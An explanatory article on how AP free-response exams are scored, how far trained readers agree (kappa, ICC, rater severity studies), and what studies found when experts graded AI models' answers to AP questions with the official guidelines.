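# Can AP exam scoring be used to audit AI reasoning in other written examinations?

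## How are AP free-response answers scored?

Advanced Placement (AP) is a program of college-level courses and exams that College Board, an American nonprofit, offers to high school students in about 40 subjects. Students take the exams each May and receive a score from 1 to 5 in July. According to College Board's *AP Program Results*, 37.0% of students who graduated from US public high schools in 2025 (1,307,781 students) had taken at least one AP exam, and 24.8% of graduates had scored 3 or higher on at least one. College Board's *Score Setting and Scoring* equates a 5 with a college grade of A or A+, a 4 with a grade from B to A−, and a 3 with a grade from C to B−. Many colleges grant course credit or a place in a more advanced course for a 3 or above, while others require a 4 or a 5. Credit can shorten a degree and lower its cost, and selective colleges also consider AP scores in admissions.

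Most AP exams have a multiple-choice section, which a computer marks, and a free-response section, which students answer in their own writing. Free-response answers usually have several parts. For example, a student might solve a calculus problem and show the working, or write a history essay. Teachers and academics, whom the program calls readers, score these answers using a scoring guideline, or rubric, that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each point. Because the points are for parts of an answer, a student who gets the wrong result can still earn partial credit for the parts that were right.

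This makes AP scoring a candidate for auditing AI reasoning, although it was not designed for that purpose. Here, an audit means checking whether and where a model's written solutions go wrong, so that someone can decide how far to rely on the model. A simpler method, the final-answer check, compares only the end result with a reference. It cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a flawed one that happens to reach the right answer, and it cannot locate the step where a failed solution went wrong. Whether AP scoring can do better depends on how readers award individual points and what they look for.

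### From draft guideline to scored answer

Work on a scoring guideline typically starts as early as two years before scoring, when a development committee prepares the exam, according to the *AP California Supplement 2018-19* (2025). The drafters can only guess how students will answer, so senior readers meet a few days before scoring begins to try the draft on real answers. Alan Feldman, who has scored the psychology exam for 35 years, explained in The Glen Echo's *Inside AP Scoring* (2026) that table leaders, experienced readers who each supervise a group, go through a few hundred sample essays. They look for answers that are correct in an unexpected way or wrong in an odd way, and decide which deserve credit. The chief reader, always a college or university faculty member, approves the result. The final guideline therefore fits the phrasings and mistakes of that year's students.

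Scoring takes place in June at the AP Reading, which ETS (Educational Testing Service) administers. ETS pays readers $30 an hour for training and scoring. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About General AP Reading Information* lists the training steps. Readers study the question and its guideline, review benchmark answers, and practice on answers that come with an explanation of the correct score. For calibration, each reader then scores a set of answers that already have agreed scores, and a scoring leader compares the reader's scores with the agreed ones and coaches the reader on the differences. According to College Board (2025), readers usually spend a full day mastering a rubric.

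The standard for calibrating readers seems to vary by subject. In psychology, Feldman said, readers work through 18 sample essays, and those who miss the standard on their first three attempts have to leave the Reading. Daniel Kelly, a U.S. History reader, told Best of SNO's *A Behind the Scenes Peek Into AP Reading* that a one-point discrepancy is enough for a table leader to flag a trainee, who then gets more training. Calibration is difficult partly because readers are teachers with their own standards. Feldman recalled colleagues objecting that they would never credit a certain answer in their own classes. At the Reading they have to credit it because every other reader will.

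Each reader learns and scores only one question. Kelly spent a whole Reading on one essay prompt, at about 600 essays a week. Readers never see a student's name or school. They must read every page, even when an essay goes off topic, because it may still earn a point partway through. Table leaders re-read papers that their readers have scored, which Math Medic's *My Big 3 Takeaways After Being an AP Exam Reader* calls backreading. Software stores every score, so table leaders can notice when a reader awards a particular point too freely. By the third or fourth day, fatigue starts to affect accuracy, according to Feldman, and readers calibrate again by scoring a sample essay with a partner.

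College Board's *2025 AP Exams* (2025) reports that more than 31,000 readers scored over 20 million responses in 2025, and College Board's *AP Reading 2025 Is Under Way* (2025) reports that more than 5,000 of the readers were new that year. The two calculus courses, AB and BC, had 2,201 readers for 447,676 students. With six free-response questions per student, each reader had roughly 1,200 answers to score on average. Calculus guidelines are therefore written so that a tired reader can make the same kind of decision quickly many times.

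### The nine points of a calculus question

Question 1 of the 2025 AP Calculus AB exam concerns an invasive plant spreading through a fruit grove. The function C(t) = 7.6 arctan(0.2t) gives the number of acres affected after t weeks, and the question supplies its derivative, C′(t) = 38/(25 + t²), which is the rate of spread. Students may use a graphing calculator. The question has four parts:

- Part A asks for the average number of acres affected over the first four weeks.
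- Part B asks when the instantaneous rate of spread equals the average rate over those four weeks.
- Part C asks for a limit expression that describes the rate of spread in the long run, and for its value.
- Part D supposes that countermeasures begin in week 4. The affected area is then A(t) = C(t) − ∫ 0.1 ln(x) dx, with the integral running from 4 to t. Students must find when A peaks between weeks 4 and 36, and justify the answer.

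The guideline in the Question 1 edition of College Board's *AP Calculus AB Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary* (2025) divides these tasks into nine points, P1 to P9. The last column of the table gives the share of AB students who earned each point, according to Taylor's *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (2025). "Method" means a correct setup.

| Point | Part | What earns it | Kind | Share earning it |
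|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | The integral of C from 0 to 4, with division by 4 | Method | 36% |
| P2 | A | 2.778, with or without working | Answer | 32% |
| P3 | B | The average rate of change, as an expression or a value | Method | 57% |
| P4 | B | t = 2.154, with the equation behind it | Answer | 38% |
| P5 | C | The limit of C′(t), or of C(t), as t goes to infinity | Method | 64% |
| P6 | C | 0, from the limit of C′(t) | Answer | 38% |
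| P7 | D | Considering where A′(t) = 0 | Method | 34% |
| P8 | D | An argument that the peak is the highest on the whole interval | Justification | 7% |
| P9 | D | t = 11.442 (or 11.441), with supporting work | Answer | 19% |

Four points go to method, four to answers and one to justification. The answer points have different requirements. A student can earn P2 by writing only a number from the calculator, while P4 and P9 require some working. P6 depends on the earlier work, so a student who writes the limit of C(t), the acreage, instead of C′(t), the rate, earns P5 but cannot earn P6.

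P8 is by far the hardest point because students must prove that a local maximum is also the maximum over the whole interval, from week 4 to week 36. The derivative of A changes from positive to negative at t = 11.442, which shows that A has a peak there but leaves open whether A is higher elsewhere in the interval. The most direct way to rule that out is to calculate A at week 4 (5.128), week 36 (1.743) and the peak (7.317), then compare the values. Students can also earn the point by showing that A rises throughout the interval before t = 11.442 and falls throughout the rest, or by giving the sign change and stating that the interval contains no other critical point.

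Readers award P9 for the correct time even when the student's argument is only local. Since 19% of students earned P9 and only 7% earned P8, more than half of the students who earned P9 had not shown that the time they found was the maximum. Checking only the final answer to part D would not have distinguished them from the students who had shown it.

This point-by-point scoring was new to AP Calculus in 2025. Karen Sleno, who has held leadership roles at the Reading, explained the change in Math Medic's *STILL Staying Out of the “Gray Zone”!* (2025). Readers used to give each answer a single score from 0 to 9, so a teacher whose class averaged 6 could not tell where students had lost points. Readers now record each point separately, so a 6 might appear as 1-1-0-0-1-1-1-0-1.

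Some rules changed along with the format. An answer without working used to earn nothing in most cases but can now earn P2. Students could once lose a point for a misused equals sign between a correct integral and a correct answer, but readers now treat it as scratch work. In Question 3, students had to use a function's continuity to justify that it takes a certain value. Someone who wrote that the function was "differentiable and continuous", without saying that differentiability implies continuity, lost P3 but could still earn P4 for the conclusion. Sleno's explanation is that teachers should learn one thing from each point. An audit needs points to be separated in this way, but one drawback was a looser standard for what students have to write down.

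The scoring rules may have changed again in 2026. College Board has published the questions in *AP Calculus AB 2026 Free-Response Questions* (2026), but searches in December 2026 found no scoring guidelines for them. College Board's *Exam Overview* for the May 2026 exam describes the guidelines as consistent every year, but the 2025 changes suggest that the broad format is more consistent than the details.

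### Carried-forward credit

When a student makes an early mistake but reasons correctly from the wrong result, readers often give credit for the later step. Question 4 of the same exam has a clear example of this carried-forward credit.

The question gives the graph of a function f, made up of two semicircles and a line segment, and defines g(x) as the integral of f from 6 to x. Part C asks for g(12) and g(0). The correct values, 9 and −9π/2 (about −14.1), earn one point each, P5 and P6. Part D asks where g is lowest between x = −6 and x = 12. One way to justify the answer is to compare g at both ends of the interval and at the two points in between where f is zero. Two of those four values come from part C. A scoring note in the Question 4 edition of College Board's *AP Calculus AB Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary* (2025) says students may use their part C values in the justification,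 P8, and may earn the answer point, P9, with any answer consistent with those values.

Suppose a student forgets to halve the area of a triangle in part C, makes a sign error, and writes g(12) = −18, losing P5. In part D, the four values of g are then 0, −14.1, 0 and −18, so the minimum seems to be at x = 12. The true minimum is at x = 0, but x = 12 follows from the value imported from part C, so the student can still earn both P8 and P9 and lose only P5 for the error.

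This is fair to the student, who has shown that they understand how to find a minimum and has already lost a point for the arithmetic error. But this rule does not apply to every point. In part C of Question 1, a student who writes the wrong limit expression cannot earn the answer point, even if they evaluate that expression correctly. An auditor would therefore have to check how a guideline treats an inherited error for each point separately.

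### Essay rubrics

In history and English, graders award points mainly for features of an essay rather than for steps. The English essay rubric has six points in three categories (thesis, evidence and commentary, sophistication) and replaced a nine-point holistic scale, according to Perfection Learning's *AP Lang Anchor Texts and Using Chief Reader Reports*. In the U.S. History document-based question, students write an essay from a set of historical sources. The points include one for a thesis, one for contextualization (setting the argument in its wider period) and one for using four of the documents. Kelly said that an off-topic essay with no thesis might still earn the document point by describing four documents in general terms.

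A calculus reader mostly compares a line of work with a short list of acceptable forms, while an English reader has to judge how well the commentary supports the thesis, which is a matter of degree. Essay points also depend much less on one another than the points in a calculus problem, where a wrong equation usually leads to a wrong answer two lines later. An essay score can therefore show that the thesis is missing or the evidence is thin, but it can't identify the sentence where an argument goes wrong. This makes calculus the more natural place to begin an audit of reasoning, though success there would not guarantee much about essays.

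### The 1 to 5 scale, and why an audit should ignore it

After the Reading, College Board combines the free-response points with the multiple-choice score into a composite, for example 109 out of 120, and converts the composite to the 1 to 5 scale. In Calculus AB, each section counts for half. The six free-response questions are worth nine points each, so one rubric point is worth a little under 1% of the total.

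The conversion depends on cut scores, the minimum composite totals for each AP score, and these are in dispute. Small panels of college instructors used to set them. In 2022 College Board began to replace the panels with what it calls evidence-based standard setting, which draws on hundreds of instructors and on data about how AP students later perform in college. It argues that the panels were erratic, citing Spanish Language, where a panel raised the share of students scoring 3 or higher from 56% in 2013 to 89% in 2014.

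Some pass rates have risen sharply under the new method. In Palazoglu's *New College Board Scoring System for Advanced Placement (AP) Exams* (2026), three University of California faculty committees report that the English Language pass rate (3 or higher) averaged about 57% from 2002 to 2024 and was about 74% in 2025, the first year of the new method. Paul Peterson, a professor of government at Harvard, calls this inflation in Education Next's *Admissions Officers Beware*. He found that the average pass rate across nine popular exams rose from roughly 52% in 2021 to 71% in 2025, and that the biggest jump in each subject came in the year of the switch. National and international tests showed no matching gain in students' knowledge.

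Trevor Packer, who heads the AP program, had answered an earlier article by Peterson with *AP Exams Are as Rigorous as Ever* in Education Next. Packer wrote that the exam questions are no easier than before and that the conversion of points into scores has simply become more precise. Peterson replies that a more generous conversion lowers the standard just as easier questions would.

Both men accept that the conversion changed. The timing of the jumps is good evidence that this change caused most of the rise, but it doesn't show whether the old cutoff or the new one was right. The new method doesn't always raise scores. College Board applied it to nine subjects in 2025, and the pass rate rose in seven, stayed level in one and fell in Physics C: Mechanics, from 76% to 72%. The large increases were in subjects whose pass rates had been below or just above 60%, which fits College Board's statement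 that it was bringing outlying subjects into line with the 60% to 80% typical of the rest. The California committees thought that, at face value, the new method was probably more robust than the panels, but they asked for more concrete evidence that it is valid and reliable.

An AI model that "scored a 5" in English Language in 2025 met a different standard from one that did so in 2024. The score also includes the multiple-choice section and doesn't show which points the model lost. Raw rubric points avoid all three problems, but Moscatiello (2026) argues in *The Decline and Fall of Rigor in Advanced Placement* that the questions have also become simpler and the rubrics more generous, especially in the humanities. If this is right, raw points from distant years aren't comparable either, and an auditor should always report the exam year with the score.

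### What an audit asks that an exam does not

An AP exam sorts students into five bands so that colleges can decide who has learned enough to skip a course. A student's total points determine the band, and losing points is normal. The average AB student earned 3.26 of the 9 points on Question 1, yet 64% of AB students received an exam score of 3 or higher.

Readers therefore look for work that deserves credit. Writing for Perfection Learning about a first Reading, a literature teacher reported that readers reward students for what they have done and do not "ding" them for what they have not. According to Feldman, psychology readers can go further when an answer is on the border of earning a point. They may look for extra correct information elsewhere in the response and use it to decide whether to award the point.

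Someone deciding whether to rely on a model, by contrast, wants to know which step failed, how serious the failure was and whether it is likely to happen again. A high total doesn't show any of this. The auditor has to look for anything wrong in the solution, including mistakes in lines that earn no points. There are many such lines because College Board allots only nine points to a question and, as Sleno observed, does not assess clear communication in every part.

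The student who wrote g(12) = −18 could earn 8 of the 9 points on Question 4. An auditor of the same solution would trace the wrong value in part C to the wrong answer in part D, because anyone relying on that solution would have looked for the minimum at x = 12.

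## How closely do trained readers agree?

College Board trains and calibrates its readers so that an answer will earn the same points whoever scores it. But only one reader scores each answer, except on the papers that table leaders re-read, so there is usually no second score to compare with the first. This is a bigger problem for an auditor than for a student, because a student's exam score adds up dozens of judgments and many of the errors cancel out. An auditor needs a verdict on a single step, and one reader's verdict is weak evidence if another trained reader would disagree with it.

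Readers can differ in severity, meaning that some tend to give lower scores than others for the same work. They can also be inconsistent, too strict on one answer and too lenient on the next, with no pattern. Severity mainly distorts comparisons. If a strict reader scores one AI model and a lenient reader scores another, the second model will look better than it is. Inconsistency scatters errors across individual points, so it makes finding the step where a model's reasoning failed harder than severity does.

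### Exact and adjacent agreement

Exact agreement is the percentage of answers to which two readers give identical scores. Adjacent agreement is the percentage on which their scores differ by one point. Testing programs sometimes add the two together, which can make agreement look much better. In a table from MTEL, the Massachusetts teacher-licensing program, scorers "agreed" on 98.7% of 1,272 answers to an open-response question. They gave identical scores to only 67.4%, and the other 31.3% were a point apart. (The table names no test, so it may only illustrate the format of such reports.)

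Adjacent agreement is useless for a single rubric point, because every score is 0 or 1 and any two scores are therefore within one point of each other. Totals can also hide disagreement. If one reader awards P1 to P6 of a calculus question and another awards P4 to P9, both give 6 out of 9. This counts as exact agreement, but the readers agree on only three of the nine points. An auditor therefore has to measure agreement on each point separately.

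### Kappa, and why it falls when answers are good

Two readers who award points at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each awarded the point at random but just as often. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

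Suppose two readers judge one rubric point on 100 answers and agree on 94, both awarding the point to 47 and both denying it to 47. Each reader awards the point to three of the other six answers. Each has therefore awarded it to half of the answers, so pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.88.

Now suppose the answers are much better. The readers both award the point to 92 and both deny it to two, and they split the other six as before, so they still agree on 94 answers out of 100. Each reader awards the point to 95 answers, so pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is only 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37.

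| Both award | Both deny | Disagree | Exact agreement | Kappa | One reader's denials that the other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 6 | 94% | 0.88 | 94% |
| 92 | 2 | 6 | 94% | 0.37 | 40% |
| 94 | 0 | 6 | 94% | −0.03 | 0% |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it becomes noticeable when more than 60% of cases fall into one category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case like the last row, where kappa is negative despite high agreement. Some researchers prefer AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that earn the point. AC1 is about 0.93 for the second row, close to the raw agreement.

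The 94% agreement rate is the right statistic for predicting how often two readers will match on the next answer, and a kappa of 0.37 is misleading for that purpose. But an auditor mostly wants to know about the failures, and there the low kappa is a fair warning. In the second row, each reader denied the point to five answers, but only two of those answers were the same. An auditor who hired one of these readers would get a list of five failures, including three answers to which the other reader would give the point.

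With a strong model, readers will usually disagree on about as many points as the model loses, which is the quantity the auditor is trying to measure. The free-response section of AP Calculus AB, for example, has 54 points. A model that earns 95% of them loses about three, and readers who disagree on 6% of points also disagree on about three.

Kappa is also sensitive to single answers when failures are rare. If the readers had jointly denied one answer instead of two, and still disagreed on six, kappa would be 0.22. With three joint denials it would be 0.47. An auditor should therefore publish the counts along with kappa, or collect many more failed answers before calculating it. *Measuring agreement among several raters* similarly recommends checking each category's contribution separately when using its own version of kappa.

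### Longer scales and several readers

Ordinary kappa treats a one-point disagreement on an essay as no better than a five-point disagreement. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that get score i from the first reader and score j from the second, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. A three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. For a single rubric point, the formula gives the same result as ordinary kappa. The formula suits essay scores, where neighboring scores mean nearly the same thing, but is less suitable for calculus totals, where a one-point difference may reflect the only step that failed.

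The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers and not from the scorers. Let A be the variance that comes from real differences between answers, R the variance from differences in severity, and E the variance left over, which is mostly inconsistency. For one reader, and for the average of k readers, the ICC is:

ICC₁ = A / (A + R + E)

ICCₖ = A / (A + (R + E)/k)

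For example, if A is 6, R is 0.5 and E is 1.5 on a nine-point question, the ICC is 6/8 = 0.75 for one reader and 6/7 = 0.86 for the average of two. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the second number directly from the first:

ICCₖ = k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁)

Readers have to check which of the two numbers a paper reports. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* reports both for three evaluators who scored 132 chatbot answers to dental patients' questions. For the question described above, MTEL reports a correlation of 0.80 between the first and second scorers, after a Spearman-Brown correction for having two scores. Undoing the correction gives a correlation of about 0.67 between single scorers.

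Another version of the ICC, the consistency ICC, leaves out R. In the example it is 6/7.5 = 0.80. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions, because a consistency ICC well above the other is a sign of systematic bias, in this case severity. An ordinary correlation coefficient can't reveal severity, because two readers' scores correlate perfectly even if one reader always scores exactly two points below the other.

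Like kappa, the ICC falls when all the answers are good. If a strong model's answers nearly all deserve 8 or 9, A might be 0.5 instead of 6, and the ICC would drop from 0.75 to 0.20 with no change in the readers. The standard error of measurement is more useful here. It is the typical gap between an answer's score and the average it would get over many scorings, and it equals the square root of R + E, or about 1.4 points in both cases. Lee and Harris (2025) note in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that it depends relatively little on which group takes the test but usually varies with the level of the score. An auditor would therefore still need to estimate it from answers as strong as the model's.

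Averaging helps only if readers make different mistakes. The *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1964 experiment in which four experienced teachers marked essay answers from 290 scripts for O level biology, an English school exam. The average correlation between two teachers was 0.64. When the experimenter averaged the teachers' scores in pairs, the correlation between the pairs' averages was 0.84. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts only 0.78. Some of the pairs may have had a teacher in common, which would explain part of the difference, because that teacher's marks were being compared with themselves.

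### Studies of AP readers

Most of the public research on how AP readers differ comes from ETS and covers exams from 2002 or earlier. For *Calibration of Essay Readers* (1986), Braun ran an experiment during a live scoring session. Each reader scored only some of the papers, in a pattern that let Braun separate the sources of variation without anyone scoring the same paper repeatedly. Braun also estimated how much reliability would improve if ETS adjusted the raw scores to remove the systematic differences. Adjusting the scores appeared more cost-effective than paying for extra readings of every paper.

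Adjusting scores can correct for a reader's severity, which is predictable, but not for inconsistency, which seems to be the larger problem. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Reliability of Advanced Placement Examinations*, concluded that inconsistency contributes much more to unreliable free-response scores than severity does, and that variation between questions matters even more than inconsistency. A student may know one topic well and another badly, so a different set of questions would produce a different score even with perfect readers.

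"Reliability" can refer to several things, so it is easy to miss how much the questions matter. Lee and Harris explain that an investigator has to decide what would change if the test were repeated, such as the readers, the questions or the day, and that no choice is always correct. Even if two readers agreed perfectly about a model's answer to one question, their agreement would be little evidence of how the model will do on the next.

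Severity can still affect many students. Engelhard and Myford (2003), in *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition*, analyzed the 1999 English Literature exam ("faculty consultant" was then the term for a reader). They used a many-faceted Rasch model, which estimates each reader's severity together with each student's ability. In its usual form, it is:

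ln(Pₓ / Pₓ₋₁) = ability − question difficulty − reader severity − step difficulty

Pₓ is the probability that an essay receives score x rather than any other, and the last term is the difficulty of moving from a score of x − 1 to x. With an estimate of each reader's severity, researchers can calculate the score a student would have received from a reader of average severity. Engelhard and Myford found that the readers weren't interchangeable. Correcting for severity would have changed the AP grade (1 to 5) of about 30% of students, almost always by one grade. The correction would not have affected some subgroups of students more than others.

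Severity is a minor source of error, smaller than inconsistency, but it can still change many grades because a small change in the composite can move a student who is close to a cut score into a different grade band. The 30% is not a count of wrong grades, because the corrected grades are themselves estimates. Longford (1994), in *A Case for Adjusting Subjectively Rated Scores in the Advanced Placement Tests*, used a different method of adjustment and similarly found that it changed the grades of an "appreciable percentage" of students in three subjects.

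A reader's accuracy can also change during the Reading. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford found statistically significant changes in accuracy among some readers of the 2002 English Literature exam, and changes in how others used the scoring scale. Fatigue may be part of the cause. Such changes are hard to detect when each essay has only one score, so in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination*, Wolfe, Myford, Engelhard and colleagues (2007) gave many readers copies of the same benchmark essays, which experienced readers had already scored.

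Severity is the easiest of these problems for an audit to fix, since one reader can score every model or a statistician can adjust the scores. Inconsistency affects a verdict on a single step more, and it is harder to reduce because the audit must pay several people to read the same solution.

### Points and essays

All this evidence on severity and changes in accuracy comes from essays. Calculus readers should agree more often because their guidelines require less judgment, but there is little direct evidence on this from AP exams.

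The closest comparison is *Multivariate Generalizability Analyses of Mixed-Format Advanced Placement Exams* (Powers and Brennan, 2009), which analyzed the scores of 20,000 students on each of two exams. Biology had four free-response questions worth ten points each, and World History had three worth nine points each. The reliability of the free-response section was 0.77 in Biology and 0.69 in World History, compared with about 0.9 for the multiple-choice sections.

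Most of that gap comes from the number of questions. The Spearman-Brown formula works for questions as well as for readers, and Powers and Brennan calculate that Biology would have a reliability of 0.71 with only three questions. On a single question, reliability would be about 0.45 in Biology and 0.42 in World History. These figures describe how reliably scores rank students against each other. If unequal question difficulty also counts as error, as it should when students must reach a fixed cut score, reliability for the full set of questions falls to 0.75 in Biology and 0.58 in World History, mainly because the World History questions differed more in difficulty.

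None of these numbers measures agreement between readers, because each answer had only one reader and Powers and Brennan could not separate a reader's error from a student's uneven knowledge. Their estimates do set a rough ceiling on random reader error, which could not have been larger than the variation left after accounting for the student's overall level and the question's difficulty. That variation had a standard deviation of about 2 points out of 10 in Biology and 1.6 out of 9 in World History, and reader error was probably a good deal smaller.

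Comparing students' scores on two essays can also understate reliability. In *The Reliability of Document-Based Essay Questions on Advanced Placement History Examinations* (1996), Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang point out that a standard history essay and a document-based one require different skills. A student who is better at one will score differently on the two, and a simple correlation counts that real difference as error.

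The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US testing program, measures agreement directly by having second scorers rescore some answers. NCES, the federal statistics agency that publishes the results, expects exact agreement to approach 100% on a simple two-point mathematics question but accepts 60% on a complex six-point writing question. It also wants kappa above 0.7 for questions with two or three score levels and above 0.6 for those with four to six.

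For the 2015 science assessment, NCES reports agreement figures for 62 questions, most calculated from about 500 answers scored twice. Exact agreement ranged from 65% to 98% and kappa from 0.51 to 0.94. Eight questions had a kappa below the agency's standard. The three lowest exact agreement rates (65%, 74% and 75%) were all on questions with five score levels, although other five-level questions reached 93% or more. On the question with 65% agreement, kappa was 0.51 but the ICC was 0.79, which suggests that most disagreements were small.

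The same results include an example of the kappa paradox. Two questions with three score levels both had 93% exact agreement, but kappa was 0.88 for one and 0.64 for the other. Anyone who saw only the percentages would think scorers had found the two equally easy.

By analogy with NAEP, calculus readers probably agree almost perfectly on P2 of the 2025 question, which needs only a number, and less often on P8, which needs an argument. This is a guess about AP, because NAEP is a different test with different scorers.

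Readers could also agree closely and still be wrong. Jeanine Pfeiffer, who scored AP Environmental Science for four years, wrote in Undark (2021) that readers marked scientifically valid answers wrong because the rubric did not list them. Supervisors sometimes added such an answer to the rubric during the week, but nobody rescored the earlier exams. Other readers told Pfeiffer that two table leaders scoring the same question had disagreed about whether to accept a valid answer, so whether a student earned the point could depend on which table scored the exam.

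Pfeiffer's essay is an opinion piece and gives no rates. A biology reader with 25 years' experience replied in the comments that none of more than 30,000 answers had fallen outside the rubric. Subject may explain part of the difference, since a question about causes of soil erosion has more acceptable answers than most calculus questions. But an agreement statistic for a single table wouldn't show the problem Pfeiffer describes, because everyone there would be making the same mistake, and averaging scores from more of those readers wouldn't correct it. As Lee and Harris put it, bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability.

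### No recent AP figures

No recent figures for agreement between AP readers appear to be public. College Board publishes the number of readers and students in each subject, the average score on each question and the distribution of exam scores. For example, the chief reader's report on the 2025 Statistics exam, by Barnet, lists 1,435 readers, 267,690 students and a mean exam score of 2.92. College Board could probably calculate some agreement figures from the papers that table leaders re-read.

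The older results are a poor substitute because the studies of the 1999 and 2002 exams concern English essays that readers scored on the old holistic scale. Even an older agreement figure for calculus totals would not show how often readers agree on P8. To find out, an auditor would have to have at least two trained readers score the same answers independently, then compare their decisions on each point.

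## What happened when experts scored AI answers with AP guidelines?

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 earned a 5 on nine of 15 AP exams, a 4 on four others and a 2 on both English exams. OpenAI collected one answer from the model to each of the 2022 free-response questions and had people grade it. One or two contractors with relevant experience graded the English, history, government and art history essays, and OpenAI graded the other answers using College Board's published guidelines.

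People also described every diagram and graph in the free-response questions in words, so GPT-4 never had to read one. For the essays, the prompt included a good sample essay from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, to discourage terse replies. OpenAI combined the free-response points with the multiple-choice score using a study website's calculators, which used point values from 2019 and 2020.

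OpenAI published only GPT-4's overall exam scores. *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* objects that the essays and their rubric scores aren't public, that it is unclear how many answers had more than one rating, and that OpenAI had a conflict of interest in assessing its own model. Without the individual rubric scores, nobody outside the company can find out where GPT-4's answers lost points.

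### Four models and three physicists

A much more detailed study, *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?* (Paul, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), tested four models on free-response questions from the AP Physics 1 and AP Physics 2 exams of 2015 to 2025. It left out 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the exam's format. Both exams use algebra instead of calculus. Physics 1 is largely mechanics, while Physics 2 includes electricity, magnetism, thermodynamics and optics.

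The models were DeepSeek R1, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT 4.1 mini. Between October and December 2025, a research assistant who had taken two semesters of college physics entered the questions on each company's website, using the free or standard version that a typical student or teacher would have.

Every question came with the same prompt, which told the model to answer as a high school student taking the exam. The model had to use only the information given, show each step with units, refer to the diagram where relevant and avoid unnecessary details. If a question asked for a graph or diagram, the model had to describe one in words. Paul and colleagues avoided special prompting techniques because they wanted to measure ordinary performance. However, asking a model to work step by step is itself a common prompting technique.

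Three physicists from three US institutions independently scored all the answers with the official guidelines, and the final score was the average of their scores. All three had advanced degrees and long experience teaching introductory college physics. AP readers have to pass a calibration on pre-scored answers, but the paper doesn't mention one for these raters. The paper's four authors also come from three US institutions, so some of them may have been the raters.

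The paper also doesn't mention hiding the source of the answers from the raters. Raters who know that a chatbot wrote an answer might search harder for mistakes or assume that a fluent explanation is correct. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) avoided this problem because its expert GRE raters didn't know that AI had written some of the essays. The AI essays averaged between 4 and 5 out of 6.

### High averages and uneven years

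All the averages were above 82%. The table gives each model's average over the ten exam years, with its worst and best years in brackets.

| Model | Physics 1 | Physics 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.1 mini | 86.6% (73.0–97.8%) | 82.5% (70.0–97.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% (72.6–100%) | 91.2% (83.2–99.3%) |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 91.7% (71.9–100%) | 84.1% (73.1–92.9%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.7% (72.0–100%) | 92.0% (84.1–97.8%) |

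Students score much lower than the models. The question averages in College Board's *AP Physics 1 Scoring Statistics* (2025) add up to 20.41 points out of 40, or 51%. On the same exam, the models scored between 73.0% (ChatGPT) and 97.7% (DeepSeek). College Board's *AP Physics 2 Scoring Statistics* (2025) reports a student average of 26.08 out of 40, or 65%, while ChatGPT scored 97.7%. The physicists may have been stricter or more lenient than AP readers, but probably not by enough to explain gaps this large.

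Scores varied widely by exam year. All four models scored at least 97.8% on the 2021 Physics 1 exam, but each lost about a quarter of the points on the 2017 exam, where the top score was 76.4%. An auditor who used only the 2021 exam would have concluded that all four had practically mastered the subject.

Some exams were hard for only some of the models. On the 2024 Physics 2 exam, Gemini scored 99.3% and DeepSeek 91.6%, but Claude scored 73.1% and ChatGPT 70.0%. For models, the choice of questions may matter more than the choice of raters, as Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang found for students.

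### Where the answers failed

Paul and colleagues also looked for recurring errors, and many of those they describe stemmed from pictures in the questions. In a 2017 Physics 1 question, two blocks slide down frictionless ramps of equal height but different shape, leave a table and fall to the floor. According to several answers, both blocks land at the same time because they leave the table at the same height. Both blocks do fall for the same length of time, but the shape of the ramp affects when each one reaches the edge of the table.

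On other questions, all four models failed. A 2018 question showed a dot at the trough of a wave on a string, and none of the models recognized that the dot accelerates toward the string's resting position. A 2016 Physics 2 question showed two charged spheres surrounded by lines of equal electrical potential, and all four got the charges' signs wrong. Because models can fail on the same questions, checking one model's answer by asking another may miss errors.

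The models got directions wrong in mechanics as well as in electricity. In a 2022 question about two moons and a planet, answers had gravitational forces pulling in opposite directions instead of the same direction. The models also misapplied the right-hand rule, which gives the direction of a magnetic force. For example, they ignored the sign of a particle's charge, which determines which way its path curves.

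In circuit questions, the models often misidentified which components were in series or parallel. A model might correctly explain that adding a parallel branch lowers the total resistance, then rank the currents wrongly because it had misread the circuit. A rater could give credit for the principle even though the model had applied it to the wrong circuit.

Some errors did not come from pictures. In a 2017 question about water pressure in a pipe, several models used Bernoulli's equation, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed and height, but left out the height term even though it mattered in this case.

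The test itself may have caused some of the graph errors. A 2022 question asked how the oscillation of a mass on a spring would change if the spring were stiffer. The models correctly described the change in frequency but didn't mention that the amplitude stays the same or where the new equilibrium is. A curve drawn by a student shows the amplitude automatically, but a model describing the curve has to state it, and this prompt also discouraged unnecessary details. The answers lacked something the guideline required, but that is weak evidence that the models misunderstood springs.

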